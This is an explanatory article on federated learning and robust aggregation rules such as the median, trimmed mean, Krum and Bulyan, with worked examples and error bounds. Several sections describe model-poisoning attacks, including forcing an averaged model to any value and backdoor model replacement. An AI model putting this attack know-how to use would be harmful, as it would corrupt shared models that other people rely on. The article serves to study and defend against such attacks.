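# Robust aggregation in federated learning and where it fails against very strong model poisoning

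## What is federated learning, and why can one malicious client ruin an averaged model?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the shared model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new version of the shared model, called the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. Photos and typed text are useful for training image classifiers and keyboard prediction, but they are often too private or too bulky to upload.

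Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, distinguish federations of businesses from federations of consumer devices, such as phones. A handful of hospitals with powerful computers can all take part in training often. With thousands or millions of phones, the server selects a small subset each round, so any one phone is unlikely to be selected repeatedly.

The server combines the clients' updates using an aggregation rule, usually an average. Even one dishonest client can badly distort an average. Robust aggregation rules, such as the median and the trimmed mean, are used instead because they are harder for a few dishonest clients to manipulate.

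### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), comes from McMahan and colleagues' paper and runs in rounds. In each round, the server selects $n$ of the $N$ clients. The parameters of the global model at the start of round $t$, written $w_t$, form a long list of numbers. Even one of the paper's small networks for reading handwritten digits has 1,663,370 of them. A round goes as follows.

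1. The server picks $n$ of the $N$ clients at random and sends them $w_t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. After a set number of passes over its data it holds a local model $w^k$.
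3. The client sends back its update, $u_k = w^k - w_t$.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} a_k u_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{d_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} d_j}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of $n$ selected clients and $d_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, so clients with more data get larger weights $a_k$. If all clients hold the same amount of data, every weight is $1/n$ and the rule is the plain mean.

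McMahan and colleagues have the clients send whole local models instead of differences, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses differences, as here, and multiplies the sum by a global learning rate that sets how far the global model moves in a round.

Clients take many training steps before they report because communication is slow and computation on a modern phone takes very little time. In one of McMahan and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, training took 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client took a single gradient step per round. FedAvg, with five passes over the local data per round and batches of ten images, took 20 rounds.

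That result holds for IID data, where all clients' data come from one distribution. The experimenters shuffled the images and dealt 600 to each of 100 clients. For a non-IID version, where the data differ between clients, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had only two of the ten digits. With the same settings, FedAvg needed 229 rounds on this version. The experimenters call this split pathological, but some degree of non-IID data is normal, because the data on a phone reflect one person's habits. Updates from honest clients therefore differ even when nobody is attacking.

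### What the server cannot see

The training data never leave the clients, so the server cannot check whether the labels are right, the examples are real, or a client trained at all. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that existing frameworks do not try to verify that a client trained correctly.

In the simplest deployments, the server can inspect each client's update, but an update can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose input is a sparse list of the words in a text, where the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, keeps the server from reading individual updates while still letting it compute their sum. The server can then no longer spot an odd update or trace it to its sender, which, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, makes an attacker's work easier. They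 also conclude that median-type rules are incompatible with the protocol, since a median cannot be computed from a sum alone. Rules that compare individual updates need a server that can read each one, so an operator who runs standard secure aggregation cannot simply switch them on.

### Who attacks, and with what

A malicious client can send any update. Much of the literature calls such clients "Byzantine", a distributed computing term for machines that behave arbitrarily. The term also covers faults without malice. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists stalled processes and skewed data samples among the practical causes, so a defence against Byzantine clients should also cover broken ones.

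If $f$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious, the attacker's share of that round is $f/n$, which can differ greatly from the attacker's share of all clients. For example, an attacker who controls 5 of 100 clients has 5% of the total, but if the server samples ten clients for a round and happens to draw all five, the attacker has half of that round.

The usual threat model gives the attacker complete control of the malicious clients and nothing else. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' version, the attacker can change these clients' training data, training procedure and trained parameters, and can switch tactics from round to round. The attacker cannot change the aggregation rule or the training of honest clients, and the server is honest.

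Attackers can use this control in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers only with the training examples on the clients under its control, for instance by swapping labels, and those clients then train as prescribed. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update itself. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes model poisoning as strictly stronger. A model-poisoning attacker can send any update that poisoned data would have produced, as well as updates that no dataset would produce. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the gap on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Making the model give the attacker's chosen word half of the time took 8 malicious participants with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning.

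Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack lowers the global model's accuracy on all inputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes this as an "availability" attack, because it aims to make the model useless, and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it. A targeted attack makes the model err only on chosen inputs. One kind is the backdoor, which is set off by a trigger. In an example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels every car with a racing stripe a bird but works normally on everything else. Other targeted attacks need no trigger. In *FL-WBC*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) study attackers who mislabel a fixed set of examples and train the model to predict those labels. The malicious clients also train on the honest task to attract less notice.

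### Why the mean gives way

For example, if four honest clients with equal weight send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for a single parameter, the mean is 1.075, so the parameter should rise by about one. If a fifth client with the same weight is malicious and sends −50, the sum becomes −45.7 and the mean becomes −9.14. The parameter then moves more than eight times as far, in the opposite direction.

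One client can move the mean by any amount. If the attacker had sent −5,000, the mean would have been about −999. The attacker can also set the mean to a specific, plausible-looking value such as −1. The honest values add up to 4.3, so it would send $5 \times (-1) - 4.3 = -9.3$.

Blanchard and colleagues state the general result. Let the server combine the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ by any linear combination

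$$F(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i v_i$$

with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. Let $U$ be any vector at all. Then one malicious client can force $F = U$. The proof is one line: the client, say number $n$, sends

$$v_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i v_i\Bigr)$$

and substituting this into $F$ cancels every honest contribution and leaves $U$. Unequal weights are no help, because a client with a small weight just sends a larger vector. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but for that it would have to know which client is the attacker. Blanchard and colleagues had in mind machines that compute gradients for a distributed system, all of them in every round, and not phones that train for several passes. The lemma is pure algebra, though, and applies to FedAvg's updates as it stands.

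The attacker needs to know the honest updates to hit $U$ exactly, but a rough estimate gets close. If the attacker in the example guesses that the honest values add up to 4.0 instead of 4.3, it sends −9.0, and the mean comes out at −0.94 instead of −1. The error is small because averaging divides it by $n$, just as it divides every client's update. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model can send a very large number without knowing anything about the honest updates.

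More worryingly, an attacker can use this freedom to produce a global model that appears to work normally. In the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement, the attacker trains a model that does the main task well but also contains a backdoor, then submits an update chosen so that averaging replaces the global model with the attacker's. With a single attacker selected in a single round, the global model reached 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. An operator who monitors only overall accuracy might not notice the backdoor.

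NIST writes that attacks on a federated model's overall accuracy usually require a large percentage of malicious clients. That can hardly apply to a server that simply averages updates, where, as Mozaffari and colleagues also say, a single client can destroy the global model by sending very large ones. The claim makes more sense for servers that filter or bound the updates they receive. However, Mozaffari and colleagues state that averaging is the only rule that federated applications implement in practice, which they attribute to its efficiency. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still lists deceitful updates and outliers among FedAvg's weaknesses.

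### Three things that "very strong" can mean

When the server uses a more robust aggregation rule than the mean, the outcome depends on the kind of attack. Researchers may call an attack "strong" because of the number of attackers, the size of their updates, or what the attackers know. These vary independently, so a claim that a rule withstands strong attacks is close to meaningless unless it specifies which kind of strength it covers.

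Sun and colleagues use "extremely strong attacks" to mean attacks with many more malicious clients in a round. In their experiments, they raise the number of malicious clients $f$ from 1 to 5 out of $n = 10$ clients. Robust rules rely in some way on honest clients outnumbering malicious ones, so they can be expected to work less well as $f/n$ approaches one half.

The −50 in the example is a "strong" attack in the sense that it is large. This is the most natural reading of the word, and the right one against the mean, but robust rules handle large values best. The median, or middle value, of the five is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the attacker had sent minus fifty million. Such a number is easy to discard or ignore because no honest value is near it. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, similarly judges that Krum and Bulyan, two rules that select updates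 by their closeness to others, typically detect large outliers but may fail against subtle manipulation. This protection against large values holds only while the attackers are few, since the median becomes −50 if three of the five clients send −50.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) distinguish attackers by whether they know the aggregation rule, and by whether they know the honest clients' data and local models or only those on the clients they control. Fang and colleagues concede that full knowledge of the honest clients is rarely realistic in federated learning, and use it to estimate the worst an attacker could do. The rule is much easier to learn, since a provider may publish it to earn users' trust. An attacker who does not know the rule can guess one, and the paper's experiments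 showed that updates crafted against one rule also damaged others, to varying degrees.

An attacker who knows the defence can look for the most harmful update that the rule will still accept, rather than sending −50. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. NIST warns that motivated adversaries can get past Byzantine-resilient rules this way, by building the defence into the attack as a constraint. Such an attack may involve only a few clients, and each of their updates may look ordinary.

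## How do the median, the trimmed mean and Krum combine updates?

A robust aggregation rule changes only the last step of a round. The clients train and report as before, but the server combines the $n$ updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ using a function other than the average. Each update is a vector of $d$ numbers, one for each model parameter. Most of the rules also drop FedAvg's weights and count every client once. FedAvg weights each client by how much data it claims to hold, so a client could gain influence by overstating that amount, which the server cannot check.

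### The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define two rules that work on one parameter at a time. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the $n$ values that the clients sent for parameter $k$, takes the middle one, and repeats this for all $d$ parameters:

$$g_k = \mathrm{med}\{u_{1,k}, \dots, u_{n,k}\}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, d$$

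If $n$ is even, the server takes the midpoint of the two middle values. The median has no parameters to set. For the five updates in the earlier example, the sorted values are −50, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the median is 1.0.

For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server sorts the values in the same way, removes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of them, and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

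$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x, \qquad 0 \le \beta < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the trimmed mean is the plain mean, and as $\beta$ approaches one half it approaches the median. With five clients and $\beta = 0.2$, the server cuts one value at each end, −50 and 1.3, and averages the rest to get $(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 = 1.0$. The server cuts at both ends because it does not know which side the attacker will be on, so it usually throws out some honest values too, such as the 1.3 here.

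The operator has to choose $\beta$ large enough that the server cuts at least as many values at each end as there are attackers. Suppose the client that sent 1.3 is also malicious and sends −50 instead. The server still cuts only one value at each end, now −50 and 1.1, so the other −50 stays in. The trimmed mean is then $(-50 + 0.9 + 1.0)/3 \approx -16$, while the median is 0.9.

### The geometric median

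The mean of a set of updates is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. Squaring is what gives a remote update so much influence, and without it the minimum is a median. Which median depends on how the server measures distance, as *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) sets out. Adding up the absolute differences over all coordinates (the $\ell_1$ norm) leads to the coordinate-wise median. Straight-line distance (the $\ell_2$ norm) leads to the geometric median, which *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) defines as any point $z$ that minimises

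$$g(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k \,\lVert z - u_k \rVert$$

with positive weights $a_k$ that add up to one. With a single parameter, equal weights and an odd number of clients, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it also gives 1.0 in the example.

No closed formula exists for the geometric median in general, so the server approximates it with a procedure called Weiszfeld's algorithm. It starts from a guess $v^{(0)}$, averages the updates with weights that shrink with their distance from the guess, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. *FedSECA* (2024) writes one step as

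$$v^{(r+1)} = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, u_i}{\sum_i b_i}, \qquad b_i = \frac{a_i}{\max\bigl(\varepsilon, \lVert v^{(r)} - u_i \rVert\bigr)}$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

One step on the example shows why large values have so little effect. Suppose the first guess is zero and all weights are equal. The update 0.9 then has relative weight 1/0.9 and contributes exactly 1 to the upper sum, as does each of the other three honest updates. The attacker's −50 has relative weight 1/50 and contributes −1. The upper sum is 3, the lower sum is 3.81, and the new guess is 0.79. An attacker who sends −5,000 also contributes −1, and the new guess is again 0.79. Further steps move the guess towards 1.0.

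But the result depends on the starting point and the number of steps. *FedSECA* uses three steps in its experiments. A server that starts from the mean of the five updates, −9.14, gets −1.93, 0.28 and then 0.86, which is acceptable. If the attacker sends −5,000, the mean is about −999, and the server only reaches −18 after three steps. A server that stops there has not computed the geometric median, and the size of the attacker's update still affects the result. Starting from zero or from the coordinate-wise median avoids this problem in the example.

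### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues named Krum after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. With Krum, the server selects one of the updates it received and discards the others, instead of computing a new middle point.

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding attackers can defeat a server that selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all others. Suppose a sixth client joins the five in the example and sends −9.14, the mean of the other five and therefore of all six. The server would select this update, because its squared distances to the others add up to about 2,087. The best honest update, 0.9, has a sum of about 2,692, because the other attacker's −50 is farther from every honest update than from −9.14.

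Krum avoids this by scoring each client's update against only the updates closest to it. The operator sets $f$, the number of malicious clients to prepare for, and the server then does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update $u_i$ it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to it. The sum is the score $s(i)$.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score. If several share the lowest score, it takes the client with the smallest identifier.

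With $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, each score covers the two nearest updates:

| Update | Nearest updates | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | **0.02** |
| 1.1 | 1.0, and 0.9 or 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| −50 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 2,590.81 + 2,601 | 5,191.81 |

Krum returns 1.0, as the median and the trimmed mean did. The mean of the four honest updates is 1.075, so all three rules come much closer to it than the plain mean, which is −9.14.

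The number $n - f - 2$ comes from the proof. Each update's score leaves out $f + 1$ other updates. At most $f$ of those can be malicious, so an honest client's score always leaves out at least one honest update, and any malicious update the score includes is no farther away than that honest one. Krum also requires $n > 2f + 2$ (at least five clients when $f = 1$), which ensures that every score includes at least one honest update. A malicious update can therefore be selected only if it lies fairly close to honest ones.

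Later papers use the name Krum for slightly different rules. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) leaves out $f$ updates instead of $f + 1$, so each score in the example covers three neighbours. The update 1.0 then scores 0.11 and 1.1 scores 0.09, so the server picks 1.1. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) counts neighbours in the same way and describes its rule as equivalent to the original, but the two rules pick different updates from these five numbers. This does no harm here, since both updates come from honest clients, but it means that two programs called Krum can give different results on the same input.

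Multi-Krum averages $m$ updates instead of returning one. Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until the server has $m$ updates, as long as $n - m > 2f + 2$. Bareilles and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the server computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With the scores in the table, $m = 3$ gives 1.0, and $m = 4$ gives 1.075, the exact mean of the honest clients. With $m = 5$ the average includes the attacker's update and the result is −9.14, so $m$ should not exceed $n - f$. In Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, a Python implementation, the user must enter the number of malicious clients, but the number of updates to keep defaults to one, so an operator who doesn't change it gets plain Krum.

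### Single coordinates and whole vectors

These rules give similar results in the example because it has only one parameter, but their results differ when there are several. If three honest clients send $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, each raising a different parameter, the mean is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, and by symmetry so is the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median is $(0, 0, 0)$, because two of the three clients sent zero for every parameter. The trimmed mean with one value cut at each end is also zero, so under either of these two rules the model doesn't change, even though every client sent a nonzero update. Krum with $f = 0$ gives all three updates the same score and breaks the tie by returning $(1, 0, 0)$, the update from the client with the smallest identifier.

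Real updates overlap far more than these, but the example shows the weakness of each approach. A coordinate-wise rule combines values from different clients' updates, so its result may not match any update that a client sent. The parameters of a neural network work together, so values that are each typical may not make a good update when combined. Krum always returns one client's complete update, so the other honest updates affect only which one it selects. If it selects a malicious update, the server adopts all of it.

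In large models, whole-vector rules can also miss a large change to a single parameter. If two honest updates to the small digit-reading network from the first section differ by 0.01 in each of its 1,663,370 parameters, the squared distance between them is about 166. A malicious client that copies an honest update and shifts one parameter by 5 adds only about 25 to the squared distance from the other honest update. The coordinate-wise median of that parameter would barely change, but Krum may well accept the malicious update. Shome and Eiers (2026) write in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* that coordinate-wise methods depend on malicious values being abnormal in individual dimensions, while distance-based methods depend on honest clients forming a cluster.

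### Bulyan

Bulyan combines the two approaches so that an update has to pass both kinds of check. It comes from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), which describes how an attacker can exploit a model's high dimension against rules such as Krum. The server runs Krum, moves the winner to a shortlist, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the shortlist holds $n - 2f$ of them. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the shortlisted values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to that median.

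The rule needs $n \ge 4f + 3$, so it cannot run on the five-client example. With seven clients and $f = 1$, the server shortlists five updates and, for each parameter, averages the three values closest to the median. At most one shortlisted update is malicious, and if its value for some parameter is extreme, the average excludes that value.

Bulyan also exists in several versions. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) shortlists $n - 2f - 2$ updates and averages the $n - 4f - 2$ values closest to the median. With seven clients and $f = 1$, it shortlists three updates and keeps a single value. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second stage as taking the median of the selected updates. Results for "Bulyan" in two papers may therefore come from rules that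 use quite different amounts of the honest clients' updates.

### Norm clipping

Norm clipping leaves the average in place and limits how long an update can be. The operator sets a threshold $\tau$, and the server shortens every update that exceeds it before averaging:

$$g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \cdot \min\Bigl(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\Bigr)$$

Clipping changes only the length of an update, not its direction. With $\tau = 2$ in the example, −50 becomes −2, the honest updates stay as they are, and the average is $(4.3 - 2)/5 = 0.46$. The parameter moves in the right direction, but less than half as far as the honest clients alone would have moved it. With $\tau = 10$, the average is −1.14, so the attacker has reversed the step. With $\tau = 1$, it is 0.58, but the server also shortens two honest updates.

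Each malicious client can contribute at most $\tau/n$ in any direction, but several of them can add up their contributions. The damage therefore grows with every attacker, and there is no threshold number of attackers at which clipping stops working. Clipping does well against attacks that depend on a very long update, so it often supplements another defence. For example, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) adds automatic clipping to a rule that clusters updates, to reduce the effect of amplified updates.

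### How many attackers each rule is built for

In the conditions below, $n$ is the number of clients in one round and $f$ is the number of those clients that are malicious. The last two columns give the largest $f$ that satisfies each condition.

| Rule | What the operator sets | Condition | Largest $f$, $n = 10$ | Largest $f$, $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | nothing | $n \ge 2f + 1$ | 4 | 49 |
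| Trimmed mean | $c = \beta n$, the values cut at each end | $f \le c$ and $2c < n$ | 4 | 49 |
| Geometric median | starting point, number of steps, $\varepsilon$ | $n \ge 2f + 1$ | 4 | 49 |
| Krum | $f$ | $n \ge 2f + 3$ | 3 | 48 |
| Multi-Krum, original version | $f$ and $m$ | $n - m \ge 2f + 3$ | depends on $m$ | depends on $m$ |
| Bulyan | $f$ | $n \ge 4f + 3$ | 1 | 24 |
| Norm clipping | $\tau$ | none | – | – |

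For whole numbers, Krum's condition $n \ge 2f + 3$ is the same as $n > 2f + 2$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues left open in the preprint of the Krum paper whether a weaker condition would be enough, and they kept the same condition in the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that a weaker condition is enough for a modified rule, Multi-Krum\*, which tolerates any $f < n/2$ because its scores leave out one fewer update.

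Because of its extra check, Bulyan can tolerate only about half as many attackers as the others. Shome and Eiers test their own defence with 9 malicious clients out of 25. For a round of that size, Krum's condition allows up to 11 attackers and Bulyan's allows up to 5.

The table treats $f$ as known, but Shome and Eiers point out that the server generally does not know how many clients in a round are malicious, so the operator has to guess. If the guess is too low, the trimmed mean keeps malicious values, as in the two-attacker case above. If it is too high, the server discards honest values needlessly. Of the rules in the table, only the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median require neither this guess nor a clipping threshold. When a rule's condition is satisfied, the proofs about it apply, but attackers can still do harm. How much depends on the error rates in those proofs.

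### Computing cost

The mean takes the least computation, since the server only adds up $n$ vectors of length $d$. For 100 clients and the network with 1,663,370 parameters, that is about 166 million additions. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean need a sort of 100 numbers for each parameter, which takes more computation, but the amount grows only slightly faster than the number of clients. The geometric median needs $n$ distances per step, so it takes a small multiple of the mean's computation if a few steps are enough.

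Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates. Blanchard and colleagues give its running time as $O(n^2 (d + \log n))$, which grows with the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs and about 8.2 billion squared differences, some 50 times as many as the additions needed for the mean. This ratio is 4.5 with 10 clients and about 500 with 1,000. The original Multi-Krum runs Krum $m$ times from scratch, which multiplies the computation by $m$, while the version that scores the updates once avoids this. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* gives $O(n^2 d)$ for Bulyan, so its repeated selection need not take much longer than a single run of Krum. Running time matters more for a server that combines updates from thousands of phones than for one that serves a dozen hospitals.

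### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

One drawback of robust rules, even in rounds without an attacker, is that they leave more noise in the combined update than the mean does. Each honest update is a noisy estimate of the direction in which the model should move, and averaging many of them cancels much of the noise. If the values for a parameter follow a normal distribution, the median of 100 clients is about as noisy as the mean of 64. The trimmed mean's noise falls between that of the mean and the median, depending on how many values the operator trims. Krum is the noisiest, because in a model with many parameters the single update it selects carries roughly the noise of one client, however many clients took part.

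The *Supplementary proofs* for AggregaThor, a system for distributed training, also state that Krum slows learning by using only one worker per step, most noticeably when nobody is attacking. They put the speed of Multi-Krum without attackers at $\sqrt{m/n}$ relative to averaging. With 100 clients, this is a tenth of the speed of averaging for $m = 1$ and nine tenths for $m = 81$. An operator who uses Krum therefore has good reason to choose a large $m$, up to $n - f$.

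The median and trimmed mean also introduce bias when honest updates are skewed, and adding more clients does not remove it. Without the attacker, the four honest updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 have a mean of 1.075, but their median is 1.05, and so is their trimmed mean with one value cut at each end. The high value of 1.3 raises only the mean. With non-IID data, the gap can be wide enough to stop the model from learning. Li and colleagues found that some robust rules failed on such data even without malicious clients.

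## What do the rules guarantee, and when must every rule fail?

The server never learns which updates came from honest clients, so no rule can guarantee recovering their average exactly. Proofs about robust rules instead bound the error attackers can cause. This bound grows with the share of attackers, and when they make up half the clients, no rule that uses only the updates can guarantee one.

### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

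Yin and colleagues analysed a setting in which each of $n$ clients holds $q$ training examples. In every round, each honest client computes the gradient over all its examples. The server combines the gradients with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean and moves the model one step. Suppose the loss is strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point $w^*$. Then after $T$ rounds, with high probability,

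$$\lVert w_T - w^* \rVert \le \Bigl(1 - \frac{\lambda}{L + \lambda}\Bigr)^{T} \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{2}{\lambda}\,\Delta$$

The first term is what remains of the distance between the starting model $w_0$ and the best model. It shrinks every round. If $L$ is nine times $\lambda$, each round removes a tenth of it, and less than 0.003% is left after 100 rounds. The second term does not contain $T$, so it remains however long training runs. Its size depends on the rule:

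$$\Delta_{\text{median}} = O\!\left( C V \left( \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{q}} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ell}{nq}} + \frac{S}{q} \right)\right), \qquad \Delta_{\text{trimmed}} = O\!\left( \frac{v d}{\varepsilon} \left( \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{q}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}} \right) \sqrt{\ell} \right)$$

The $O$ hides fixed constants and smaller terms. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$, $L$ | lower and upper limits on how sharply the loss curves |
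| $\alpha$ | attacker share $f/n$ (of all clients and of each round, since everyone takes part) |
| $\beta$ | fraction of values that the trimmed mean cuts at each end, at least $\alpha$ |
| $d$ | number of model parameters |
| $V^2$ | limit on the variance of the gradient from one example |
| $S$ | limit on how skewed that gradient is in any coordinate |
| $v$ | limit on how often that gradient takes extreme values |
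| $\varepsilon$ | safety margin below one half; for the trimmed mean, $\beta \le \tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ |
| $C$ | a factor that grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, about 4 for $\varepsilon = \tfrac16$ |
| $\ell$ | $\log(nq\hat{L}D)$, where $D$ is the diameter of the region that the parameters may occupy and $\hat{L}$ combines the smoothness limits of the single parameters |

If only $\alpha$, $n$ and $q$ vary, the median's error scales as $\alpha/\sqrt{q} + 1/\sqrt{nq} + 1/q$. The trimmed mean's error scales as $\alpha/\sqrt{q} + 1/\sqrt{nq}$, provided the operator keeps $\beta$ proportional to $\alpha$. The term $1/\sqrt{nq}$ is ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if the server pooled all $nq$ examples. The median's extra $1/q$ comes from skewed gradients and matters mainly when each client holds fewer examples than there are clients.

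Attackers add $\alpha/\sqrt{q}$ to the error, where $\alpha$ is the share of clients that are attackers and $q$ is the number of examples per client. With 100 clients, 600 examples each and 10% attackers, this term is about 0.004, the same as the sampling error. With 10,000 clients and the same share of attackers, the sampling error falls to 0.0004, but the attackers' term is still 0.004. Reducing it requires more data per client or a smaller share of attackers.

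A short proof in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) helps explain why. If the server cuts at least $f$ values at each end, it removes any malicious value higher than every honest value, because that value must be among the top $f$. The same applies at the low end, so every remaining malicious value lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The attackers can still pull the average towards one end of that range. Honest gradients computed from $q$ examples scatter by about $1/\sqrt{q}$, and a malicious share $\alpha$ of the clients can use that scatter to shift the result by about $\alpha/\sqrt{q}$.

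A better rule would not remove this term. Yin and colleagues prove that any algorithm for estimating the mean of normally distributed data has an error at least on the order of $\alpha/\sqrt{q} + \sqrt{d/(nq)}$, with a probability that does not shrink as the amount of data grows.

They also tested the rules on handwritten digits, with one client in ten training on swapped labels (0 for 9, 1 for 8 and so on). With the mean, a small neural network reached 94.3% accuracy without an attacker and 77.3% under attack. The median raised accuracy under attack to 87.4%, and the trimmed mean raised it to 90.7%.

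### What the rates assume

Yin and colleagues' theorems depend on several conditions that federated learning often does not meet:

- All examples come from one distribution. With non-IID data, a further error remains that no rule can remove.
- The gradient of a single example has bounded variance. The median also needs bounded skewness, and the trimmed mean needs extreme values to be rare. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out how much depends on these extra conditions. If only the covariance of the gradients is bounded, coordinate-wise rules can have an error proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha d}$, while the best estimators achieve $\sqrt{\alpha}$. For the digit-reading network with 1,663,370 parameters, that is a factor of about 1,290.
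- The operator knows an upper limit on the number of attackers, which the trimmed mean needs for setting $\beta$. Even for the median, the attacker share must leave enough room below one half.
- Every client takes part in every round and sends one gradient, unlike in FedAvg.

The room that the median needs depends on the size of the model. Its theorem requires

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(1 + nq\hat{L}D)}{n(1-\alpha)}} + 0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{q}} \le \frac12 - \varepsilon$$

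so $n$ has to be more than four times $d$, even before the logarithm makes it larger. For the digit-reading network, this means over 6.6 million clients in every round. The trimmed mean's theorem has no such condition, but its error limit grows in proportion to $d$. Neither theorem therefore says much about a neural network trained by a few dozen clients, and the good results in the ten-client experiment are evidence of a different kind.

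Neural networks also do not have bowl-shaped losses. For losses of other shapes, Yin and colleagues guarantee only that the gradient of the true loss has length at most $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta$ in at least one round. A short gradient means that the loss is nearly flat around the current model, which can also happen when the model is poor.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that most earlier analyses assumed full participation and a single local step. They extend the theory to sampled clients that take $K$ local steps, provided no round contains more attackers than the rule allows for. The remaining error is of order $\frac{f}{n}\bigl(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\bigr)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in one gradient and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' data differ. Extra local steps reduce the noise, since each update averages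 $K$ gradients, but they do not reduce $\zeta^2$.

### Limiting the error by the spread of honest updates

*Fixing by Mixing* introduced a criterion that needs no assumption about how the updates are distributed. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average may be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. Since the server doesn't know who is honest, this has to hold for every possible group $H$ of $n - f$ clients:

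$$\lVert F(u_1, \dots, u_n) - \bar{u}_H \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert u_i - \bar{u}_H \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{u}_H$ is the average of the group. A smaller $\kappa$ means a stronger guarantee, and the plain mean has no finite $\kappa$. In the earlier example, the honest updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 have a mean of 1.075 and a variance of about 0.022. For the median with $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, the proven value of $\kappa$ is 7.1. This limits the error to about 0.39, so the median stays between 0.68 and 1.47 whatever the fifth client sends.

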